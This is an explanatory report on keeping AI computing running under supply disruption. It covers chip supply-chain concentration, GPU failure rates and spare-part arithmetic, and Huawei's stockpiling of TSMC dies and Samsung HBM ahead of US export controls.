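# Keeping AI Computing Running Under Disruption: Stockpiles, Access Through Partners and Hardware Replacement

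## What AI computing depends on and how its supply can fail

Compute is the computing power available to train or run AI models. Almost all of it comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models require. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Only a few firms can make accelerators, the chips eventually wear out, and many users access them in data centres owned by someone else, often in another country. An operator or government that wants its computing to survive a disruption can hold spare hardware, spread its access among trusted partners, or change when it replaces old hardware. How much protection each option provides depends on how accelerators are made and who controls them afterwards.

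### From silicon to an hour of rented computing

An accelerator starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Nvidia and most other designers don't own factories to make these dies, so they send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the dies on silicon wafers. For the finest features, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90%.

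That figure is for one company, and Taiwan's own share is less certain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the island's share of leading-edge logic at 92%, but the number comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC has since begun making four-nanometre chips in Arizona. The market researcher TrendForce uses a broader category that includes every process from 16 nanometres down. It put Taiwan's share of world capacity at 68% in 2023 and projected 60% for 2027, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. Another TrendForce forecast, reported by SemiMedia, puts Taiwan's share of advanced output at about 55% by 2030. Current accelerators use processes of three to five nanometres, so the higher figures are closer to Taiwan's share for AI, though production in Arizona lowers it somewhat.

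The logic die is little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares at 50%, 33% and 18% in the second quarter of 2026; a year earlier, SK Hynix had 64%. Memory is also the most expensive part. The research group Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of what the four big American designers spent on chip components at the end of 2025, compared with 13 to 14% for logic dies.

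TSMC then joins the logic die and the memory stacks using its chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process, which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so this step is hard to avoid. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of it at 90%.

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. By late 2025 it accounted for about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Akimitsu cites analysts who give one firm 86% of the accelerator market. The figures probably differ because of chips such as Google's TPUs, which Google has mostly kept for its own data centres, so a count of open-market sales would miss them.

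Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography machines score about 10,000, packaging 8,100, and HBM 4,174, or about 3,900 using Counterpoint Research's newer shares. Cloud computing, at the customer's end, scores 1,410. Customers who lose a cloud provider can switch to another, but chip designers who lose TSMC's packaging lines have few alternatives.

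Concentrated supply does not necessarily mean high prices. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. China refines almost all gallium, but the metal makes up so little of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, and Akimitsu concludes that the danger with such inputs is being unable to get them. HBM makes up 63% of component cost, so a 10% rise in its price adds about 6% to the bill for parts, and memory buyers have to worry about price as well as availability.

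The finished accelerator goes into a server alongside ordinary processors, network cards and storage, and the server goes into a data centre with cooling and a grid connection. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole facility draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, and notes that chips may take additional time to come online after delivery.

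The last link is a contract with a cloud company, which owns the servers and rents them by the hour to small customers and for years at a time to large ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most developers of frontier AI models do not own the chips they use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to Akimitsu, though this figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI. AI compute is more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

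### Stock and flow

The industry calls the accelerators already in service the installed base. The chips that factories deliver each quarter add to it. Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing capacity delivered each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

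Growth at that pace quickly shrinks the share of total capacity that existing hardware supplies. If total capacity is K today and grows by a factor of G each year, it will be K × G^t after t years. Today's hardware will still supply K if none of it has failed or been retired, so its share of the total will be 1/G^t.

| Yearly growth factor G | After one year | After two years | After three years |
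|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% |

The top row shows a hypothetical slowdown, the middle row uses the October 2026 estimate, and the bottom row uses an older Epoch AI figure for growth since 2022. Juniewicz and You see some signs that growth is slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

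The calculation assumes steady growth and applies the growth rate of new deliveries to the total stock. The two rates match only when deliveries have grown evenly for a long time, which they have not. After the surge of 2023, the stock was small compared with new deliveries, so for a while it grew faster than they did. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. By November 2026, the growth rate for total capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was 2.6-fold a year, close enough to 2.5 for the middle row to serve as a rough guide. The percentages are also upper limits, since some of today's hardware will go out of use in the meantime.

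A chip does not slow down when its share of total computing power falls. An accelerator that runs a hospital's diagnostic model today can still run that model in three years. It becomes less adequate only if its users must keep up with rivals or their own needs grow.

### Four ways the supply can fail

An earthquake or a blockade could halt chip production in Taiwan, and a fault at a single memory maker could delay chips whose logic dies are ready. How soon customers notice depends on which production step stops. Epoch AI assumes that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. A halt in die production alone would therefore take some months to reach buyers, while a halt in packaging would take about two. Recovery is much slower. CNAS estimates that a new plant takes two to four years or more to build. In the meantime, a government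 cannot quickly increase the supply of chips, but it can change who gets the remaining ones, for example through a priority-rated order, which a manufacturer must by law fill before others.

The installed base keeps running through all this, so the immediate loss is growth. At G = 2.5, a six-month halt would leave world capacity 37% below where it would otherwise have been. Filling that gap from storage would require a stockpile of accelerators equal to 58% of everything in service on the day deliveries stopped, or 150% for a full-year halt. Nobody can stockpile enough to sustain the world's growth, but a reserve can realistically protect existing services or a few chosen users. Countries would also suffer unequally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

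Fire, flood, attack or a grid failure can shut down a working data center. Factories still deliver chips, but new orders take weeks or months to help, so users of the services that ran there need other accelerators that already have power and a network connection. Losing a single site can also remove more computing than before. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to 300,000 the following June. Total capacity doubles only about every nine months, so the largest site will hold a growing share of the world's compute if both trends continue.

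A supplier or a government may withdraw permission to buy or use AI hardware even when the hardware works. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China broadly since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year, as Epoch AI recounts. China has imposed controls further up the supply chain, putting gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banning its export to the United States in 2024, Akimitsu notes. A company that owns accelerators and houses them in its own building keeps them when sales stop, at least until it needs parts or software updates, but a company that rents can lose all its rented computing on the day the provider closes its account.

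Finally, hardware may wear out when no replacement is available. This is the slowest of the failures and usually follows a long halt in deliveries or a lasting ban. How soon it happens depends on service life, the time hardware stays in use before it fails or its owner retires it. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figures are disputed. Service life differs from accounting life, the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of hardware in its books, and from how long hardware is used to train frontier models. In Epoch AI's analysis of leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and the chips stayed in use for other work after that.

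### Reserves, partners and replacement

A compute reserve is hardware, or a contractual claim on hardware, that someone keeps available for an emergency. At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *Promoting and Protecting Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2025), Taiyin Yang, a former executive of the drug company Gilead, argued for safety stocks along the whole chain and for reserved production capacity that is "ready, not dormant". Keeping AI hardware ready is harder than storing it, because an accelerator in a warehouse has no power, cooling or network. A physical reserve also ages. If an operator's compute grows as fast as the world total, a reserve equal to 10% of it today will equal 4% after a year and 1.6% after two. A claim on a working data centre avoids both problems, since the provider keeps the machines running and replaces old ones, but it is worthless if the site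 burns down or the provider's government forbids the service. Keeping chips idle also costs more during a shortage such as that of 2026, when other buyers would pay for them at once.

Spreading access means arranging in advance to move work elsewhere. Russell Allgor of Amazon told the same forum that the company stocks most items in more than one warehouse, so that customers do not notice a power cut at one of them. Cloud providers do much the same with availability zones, which are separate data centre sites that back each other up within a region. Across borders, users need trusted partners, meaning countries or firms that a supplier government allows to receive restricted chips, computing or models. Spreading access is well suited to the loss of a site, if the other sites have room. Its weakness is common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent backups.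 Two data centres on different continents may still depend on TSMC for their next chips and on the US government for their licences. A second site on the same grid adds even less protection.

The remaining strategy concerns the refresh cycle, the interval at which an operator replaces one generation of hardware with the next. In ordinary times, keeping old machines adds little capacity. If installations grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, accelerators more than four years old make up under 3% of everything ever installed. They also use more energy for the same work: Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, according to Epoch AI. Old machines matter more if deliveries stop. An operator whose fleet had grown at the same pace, and who kept retiring machines at four years, would lose about 6% of its capacity after one year without deliveries,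 16% after two years and 40% after three. However, early replacement can bring new functions, such as attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographic report about its identity or state that an outside party can check. Keeping old hardware longer therefore preserves capacity but delays the spread of such functions to the whole fleet.

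## How often AI hardware fails and how many spares a cluster needs

The number of spare accelerators a cluster needs depends mainly on how many of its chips fail permanently each year. Published figures imply annual rates from under 0.5% to 9%, and much of the gap arises because studies define failure differently. A GPU that stops a training job can work again after a restart, and only a permanent failure uses up a spare.

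### Three failure records

The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs at a time. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 100,000 GPU-years of its operation. Titan's GPUs failed in two main ways. In an off-the-bus failure, the server loses contact with the GPU. In a double-bit error, two bits of memory flip together, and the error-correcting circuits can detect the fault but not repair it. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of 19,319 Titan GPUs, counts 1,127 whose first failure was off-the-bus and 3,093 whose first failure was a double-bit error, together about 22% of the GPUs studied.

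Titan also used far more GPUs than it could hold at once. The records cover more than 30,000, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), so Oak Ridge must have installed over 11,000 replacements, some probably as a precaution. Starting in 2016, a cheap resistor that corroded caused many of the failures, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* links to heat and usage. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) notes that the older batch of GPUs had many more recorded failures than the newer one. GPUs at the top of a cabinet also failed sooner than those at the bottom, where the cold air came in.

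Meta's record covers a much shorter period and much newer chips. The company trained its Llama 3 405B language model on 16,384 H100s running in sync, so a fault in one GPU could force the whole job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions over 54 days, 47 planned and 419 unplanned. Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148, high-bandwidth memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

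The third record comes from Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, with both periods ending in March 2025. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors and the H100s had 1,821. Over the same periods, staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults.

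Memory was the H100s' weak point. An H100 on Delta went 88,768 hours on average between uncorrectable memory errors, compared with 283,271 hours for an A100. Much of the difference comes from size, since each H100 there has 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 has 40. Both chips can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare, but Nvidia gave the H100 the same 512 spare rows as the A100 despite its larger memory. The swap failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s. Other parts of the H100 were more reliable than the A100's. For example, the small processor that handles control tasks had 3,857 errors on the A100s and three on the H100s.

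### Where the 9% figure comes from

The widely quoted annual failure rate of 9% is an extrapolation from the Llama 3 run. Adding the 148 faulty GPUs to the 72 memory faults gives 220 failures in 54 days, and scaling up to a year gives:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.091

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* published this rate, together with a figure of 27% over three years. (Compounding 9% gives 25%, because a GPU that has already died cannot die again.)

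However, Meta counted interruptions, and an interruption does not always mean a dead chip. When a fault stops a job like this, software usually restarts it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Meta's staff had to step in only three times in the 54 days, but that does not show how many GPUs were dead, because automation can swap out a server with a broken chip as easily as one that needs a reboot.

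Delta's records show that staff replaced one A100 for about every 3,700 critical errors. More than half of those errors were memory-access faults, which a bug in a user's program can also cause. But Delta also had nearly a thousand control-processor errors for each A100 replaced, and those almost always left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server.

The replacements amount to 0.4% of A100s and 0.8% of H100s a year. There were so few that the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those in a training cluster, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

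Newer data from Meta point to a rate well below 9%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, the two causes behind the 9% now come to about 3.2% per GPU per year. Memory faults fell only from 3.0% to 2.4%, but faulty GPUs fell from 6.1% to 0.8%. Meta attributes the improvement to its work on specific failure modes and its quick isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Debugging cannot repair a dead chip, so many of the faulty GPUs in the Llama 3 run were probably repairable or not broken at all. Some of the improvement may not reflect fewer hardware failures, because a failing GPU that Meta isolates early cannot interrupt the job later.

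The same paper gives a much worse figure for larger jobs, with Meta having a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 29% per GPU per year. This again counts interruptions of every kind. The 32,000 GPUs used HBM3, the memory of the H100 generation, so their failure rates may not apply to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.

| Record | What counts as a failure | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
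| Llama 3 run | Any unplanned interruption | 17% |
| Llama 3 run | Interruption from a faulty GPU or its memory | 9.1% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruption from a faulty GPU or its memory | 3.2% |
| Delta, H100s | GPU replaced | 0.8% |
| Delta, A100s | GPU replaced | 0.4% |

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or 17.5% a year, which belongs with the top row. Even the top row leaves out manual interruptions. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 of these in three months, mostly because engineers wanted to change the code or test new settings.

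Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* disputes the common claim that a busy AI GPU lasts three years at most, which it traces to an investor's anonymous post quoting an unnamed Google architect. It cites survival curves from Titan, where over 95% of GPUs in the coolest part of the cabinets were still working after three years. After six years, over 90% were still working in the best positions there and over 60% in the worst. These rates correspond to yearly losses of under 2% and about 8%, so even within the coolest part of one machine, a GPU's position could change its risk by a factor of four or more. Titan closed because newer hardware was a better use of the money, not because its GPUs had worn out. Goedecke also reports that Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server.

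### Early failures, repairs and returns

Failure rates also change with age. Engineers often describe this with a bathtub curve, in which failures are common at first as defective units fail, then settle at a low level and rise again as parts wear out. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models on a previously unused cluster and attributes a higher chance of faulty GPUs to its newness. The Delta H100s may have been in this early phase during their 146 days. Titan's resistor failures fall at the other end of the curve, appearing more than three years after the machine opened.

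A few bad units can cause a large share of errors. An earlier version of the Delta study estimated that without the worst GPUs, the average time between errors on a server would have risen from 67 hours to 190. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, though some of the searches took days. Operators therefore benefit from stress-testing new hardware before relying on it. The same applies to hardware held in reserve, because an accelerator that has never been run may be faulty.

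Many failed GPUs can go back into service. A reset or reboot is often enough, though the time it takes varies widely. One H100 server on Delta came back after two minutes, while another took 19 hours. A GPU that has dropped off the bus may only have a loose connection. Deeper repairs need the manufacturer or a specialist workshop. Titan went through three rounds of rework, two of them on the mechanical assembly that held the GPUs.

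A warranty return removes the chip from the cluster until a repaired or new one arrives. The operator needs a spare in the meantime, so a warranty saves money but may not reduce the number of spares needed. Replacement also depends on the manufacturer having stock and being allowed to ship it. Under an export ban or a long halt in production, the customer might get a refund instead of a replacement.

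### The other parts of a server

An accelerator can't be used if its server won't run. In the Llama 3 run, host server parts such as network cards, drives, processors and power supplies caused 21 interruptions, or 5% of the total. Three of the 21 came from power supplies. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have about 87 interruptions a year from host server parts, including roughly 12 from power supplies.

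Drives did worse in Meta's later job, causing 30 interruptions. Many were due to a firmware bug that locked drives into read-only mode, a common-cause failure that identical spares would not have fixed. Cooling caused only two interruptions, but that count excludes damage to GPUs that keep running. Poor cooling also shortens their life, as happened in Titan's upper cages.

Network links fail often because a cluster has so many of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection that assumes an optical transceiver fails permanently once every 10 million hours and briefly drops its connection once every 300,000. With five transceivers per GPU, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose about 44 transceivers a year and have about four brief drops a day. The paper also cites Alibaba's measurement that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail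 each month. With one such link per GPU, the same cluster would have about 68 link failures a year. Operators can stock spare cables, transceivers and power supplies for a small fraction of what the GPUs cost, and lacking one of these parts can leave eight GPUs idle.

### Standby machines

Some spares have to be running already, because a training job that needs all of its servers stops when one fails and can't resume until another replaces it. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU training run that used 60 servers and kept four more on standby, a margin of 6.7%. The run had hardware problems almost every week.

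The Delta study estimates how large this margin should be. Its servers were available about 99.4% of the time, which amounts to about nine minutes of downtime a day. Cui and colleagues simulated a large job running on such servers and found that it would need 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. They estimated that this extra capacity would cost over $1 million a month. If each server were itself available 99.9% of the time, 2% extra would be enough. The earlier version of the study found that, with a 1% chance of a GPU failure each hour, a job on 800 GPUs needed 20% extra capacity if recovery took 40 minutes and 5% if it took five.

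Better software can replace some standby hardware. Meta's older method restarted all 100,000 GPUs after each failure, which took 10 minutes out of every 18 and left 44% of the time for training. Its new method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others keep training. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

### How many spares to keep on the shelf

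Standby machines cover the minutes or hours until a server recovers. If a chip is dead and a new one takes months to arrive, the operator needs spares to last until then. Let N be the number of accelerators in service, r the share that fail permanently each year, and L the wait for replacements in years. The expected number of failures during the wait is:

λ = N × r × L

For 10,000 accelerators, a 9% annual failure rate and a six-month wait for replacements, the expected number of failures during the wait is λ = 10,000 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 450. An operator with exactly 450 spares would run out almost half the time. If failures are independent and the rate is steady, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 21 here. To be 95% sure of having enough, the operator needs roughly 1.645 standard deviations more than the mean,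 or 485 spares.

Without replacements or repairs, the share still working after t years is (1 − r)^t. The table repeats both calculations for r = 3%, close to the rate from Meta's newer job, and r = 0.8%, the rate at which Delta replaced its H100s.

| Permanent failures a year | Expected failures in six months | Spares for 95% confidence | Working after three years | Working after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
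| 9% | 450 | 485 | 75% | 62% |
| 3% | 150 | 170 | 91% | 86% |
| 0.8% | 40 | 51 | 98% | 96% |

The failure rate matters most to the number of spares needed, because the evidence leaves it uncertain by a factor of ten. The wait for replacements has just as direct an effect, and doubling it to a year at a 9% failure rate would raise the requirement to about 950 spares. Raising the confidence of having enough spares from 95% to 99% adds only about 15. If technicians can quickly return two-thirds of failed accelerators to service, planners can treat a 9% failure rate as 3%.

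Even 485 spares are under 5% of the cluster, far less than the 58% needed to make up for six months of lost growth.

The model's most dangerous assumption is that failures are independent. If every failure destroyed a whole server with eight accelerators, the average loss would still be 450 accelerators in six months, but an operator would need about 550 spares to be 95% confident of having enough. A shared defect is far worse. Titan had 18,688 GPU slots and took in over 11,000 replacements, many times more than an operator would have predicted from its early failures. Spares from the same batch would have had the same defective resistor. Operators can reduce this risk by buying spares from different production runs, though the spares must still be compatible with the rest of the cluster.

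The long-term survival figures also assume that old chips fail no faster than new ones. If parts begin to wear out after three or four years, fewer will be left after five years than the table shows. The operator can slow the decline by running the chips cooler and giving the most demanding jobs to the healthiest ones. In July 2017, Oak Ridge began considering GPU age when assigning jobs on Titan.

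### Taking parts from broken servers

When deliveries stop, an operator can also cannibalise broken servers, moving their working parts into others. This helps because failures are scattered across the cluster, leaving working accelerators in broken servers. In the earlier example, 10,000 accelerators sit in 1,250 servers of eight, and 9% fail each year. After three years, 75% of the accelerators still work, but the chance that a given server still has all eight working is 0.91^24, or about 10%. Only about 130 servers would be complete. Technicians could fill about 940 by moving the surviving accelerators together. At a failure rate of 3%, this would raise the number of complete servers from about 600 to 1,140.

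Moving working parts between broken servers gains less if the operator's jobs can run on a server with seven working accelerators, as many smaller jobs can. A host server with a dead circuit board can also supply parts, since it may still contain eight good accelerators. Moving parts takes skilled staff and careful testing, because it can damage the parts and cause new connection faults.

Hardware design limits how far operators can reuse working parts from failed machines. The H100s in Delta come in a module that also contains the server's main processor, so a technician has to move both together, and a fault in one can make the other useless. High-bandwidth memory is even harder to reuse because it is bonded into the same package as the logic die, and a data centre technician cannot move a good memory stack from one accelerator to another. This memory caused 23% of the interruptions in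 Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other component.

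## Huawei's stockpile of foreign chip parts

Through 2025, Huawei kept its Ascend accelerators in production largely with foreign parts obtained despite US restrictions or just ahead of them. It stored logic dies and high-bandwidth memory rather than finished accelerators, so the stockpile's usefulness depended on having enough of both.

### Logic dies through an intermediary

US export controls bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei got around the ban by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. They estimate that TSMC supplied 2.9 million Ascend dies in all, which works out at roughly $170 each. Sources gave the Washington think tank CSIS a lower estimate of more than 2 million dies, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired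 Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

In October 2024, TSMC stopped shipping to a Chinese customer while it investigated how one of its chips had ended up in a Huawei product (Fortune, 2025). SemiAnalysis heard a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers through a different firm, but could not verify it.

The best physical evidence comes from TechInsights, an Ottawa company that takes chips apart to see who made them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), it opened several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, and found TSMC dies and an older generation of memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardowns establish where the parts came from, but so few samples can't be used to work out how many Huawei had.

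Huawei used its stockpile of TSMC dies to build accelerators while SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, learned to make the dies itself. CSIS put the share of usable chips from SMIC's seven-nanometre lines at around 20% in early 2025. Without the TSMC dies, Huawei would have made far fewer accelerators in 2024 and 2025.

### The buying window before the memory ban

Huawei got most of its memory through a rush of purchases before the deadline for complying with US export controls. On 2 December 2024, the US government announced controls on sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and gave companies until 31 December to comply in full. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million. The exact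 timing is doubtful, because 7 million is a lot for one month and the same article describes Samsung's rush as lasting the whole quarter. Officials and the press had been discussing the controls for months, so buyers had plenty of time to order before the announcement.

Advance notice creates a buying window because both sides of the market gain from trading early. Suppose a memory stack costs 1 today, will be worth v if a ban arrives, and can be resold for s if it does not. If the chance of a ban is p, and storage and interest are ignored, buying extra pays when:

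p × v + (1 − p) × s > 1

If a ban would make the stack worth five times its price, and the buyer could otherwise resell it for 80% of what it cost, buying is profitable on average whenever the chance of a ban is above about 5%. A credible rumour of a ban is therefore enough reason to buy. The seller also wants to ship as much as it can before the deadline, because it is about to lose a market.

Advance notice of export controls helps a buyer stockpile only if a supplier has parts to sell. Samsung had memory to sell in late 2024 because it had failed to get its memory into Western accelerators and needed other customers. Two years later, memory was so scarce worldwide that the same notice would have let a buyer stockpile much less. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect the three big suppliers to be less willing to risk breaking the rules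 for Chinese buyers when everyone else wants their output.

Chinese companies can often keep buying foreign chipmaking equipment after a US rule takes effect. Washington routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch firms from its equipment controls and relies on their governments to impose similar ones, which in many cases takes six months or never happens. Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines from Japan, and the Japanese makers charge extra for rush orders. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it. The US had not done so by September 2025, when Patel and colleagues called for it to. The tools were still a good purchase because, unlike a die, which can go into only one accelerator, a machine can keep making chips for as long as its owner can maintain it.

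### How many accelerators the parts could make

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's own system, describes the accelerator package as two identical compute dies sharing eight memory stacks. With D dies and M stacks in store, the number of 910Cs that Huawei could build is:

N = min(D ÷ 2, M ÷ 8)

The 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million accelerators, and Samsung's 11.4 million memory stacks are enough for 1.43 million, so memory runs out slightly sooner. All 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.63 million accelerators, which would make the dies the limit.

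Neither version allows for losses in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, while CSIS's industry sources gave a figure of about 75% for the 910C. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei received only 80% of the 13 million stacks and that other Chinese firms received the rest.

| Stock | Quantity | 910Cs supported | With 20% packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, higher estimate | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
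| TSMC dies, lower estimate | 2 million | 1 million | 0.8 million |
| HBM from Samsung | 11.4 million | 1.43 million | 1.14 million |
| HBM from all suppliers | 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.3 million |
| Huawei's assumed share of that HBM | 10.4 million | 1.3 million | 1.04 million |

If a failed package wastes both its dies and its memory, packaging losses reduce output but do not change which part is scarcer. That depends on the estimates used. Memory is the limit if the higher die estimate and Huawei's assumed share of the memory are correct, but under the lower die estimate, dies are the limit for every estimate of memory.

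Huawei also made the older 910B, which has one die and 64 gigabytes of memory, equal to four stacks of the kind it had stockpiled. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That mix needs 11.6 million stacks, again very close to what China had bought.

Huawei's stocks of foreign dies and memory were roughly in balance, but memory became the bottleneck because China could replace only the dies with domestic production. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. With the TSMC dies, that makes 5.4 million, enough for 2.7 million 910Cs, while the stored memory supports at most 1.63 million.

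A buyer can use the same calculation for any product, dividing the quantity of each part by the number one unit needs and taking the smallest result as the number of units the stock can make. Parts beyond what those units need go unused, so adding to a part already in surplus gains nothing. For the 910C, a balanced stock holds four memory stacks for every die. A buyer who expects to find dies elsewhere should hold more memory than that.

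Huawei also needs parts outside the chip package. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 accelerators with 6,912 optical transceivers, and SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei had its network switch chips made at TSMC through shell companies and stockpiled those too.

### The forecast and what happened

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They expected the TSMC dies to last up to nine more months and the foreign memory to run out by the end of the year. After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT for memory, and they thought CXMT could make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 250,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million if it had enough memory for all its dies.

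Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei puts 2025 production at 800,000, almost exactly the forecast. This agreement supports the forecast less than it appears to, because Epoch AI's model also starts from about 13 million stacks and uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's factories.

The memory lasted somewhat longer than SemiAnalysis had predicted. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had drawn on its 10.4 million stacks to make about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. Including packaging losses, those chips would have used 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs or about five months of production at the 2025 pace. Some of the 2025 accelerators also used smuggled memory, which saved stock for perhaps 150,000 more. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used up the stockpile in 2026.

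Total production then rose instead of falling. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million units, close to the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, including stock saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
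| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these accelerators have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR around a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, probably close to that used in phones and laptops. It moves data at half the speed of the 910C's memory. The lower speed matters less for processing a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than for generating an answer, which requires fetching the language model's weights from memory repeatedly. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which generates answers.

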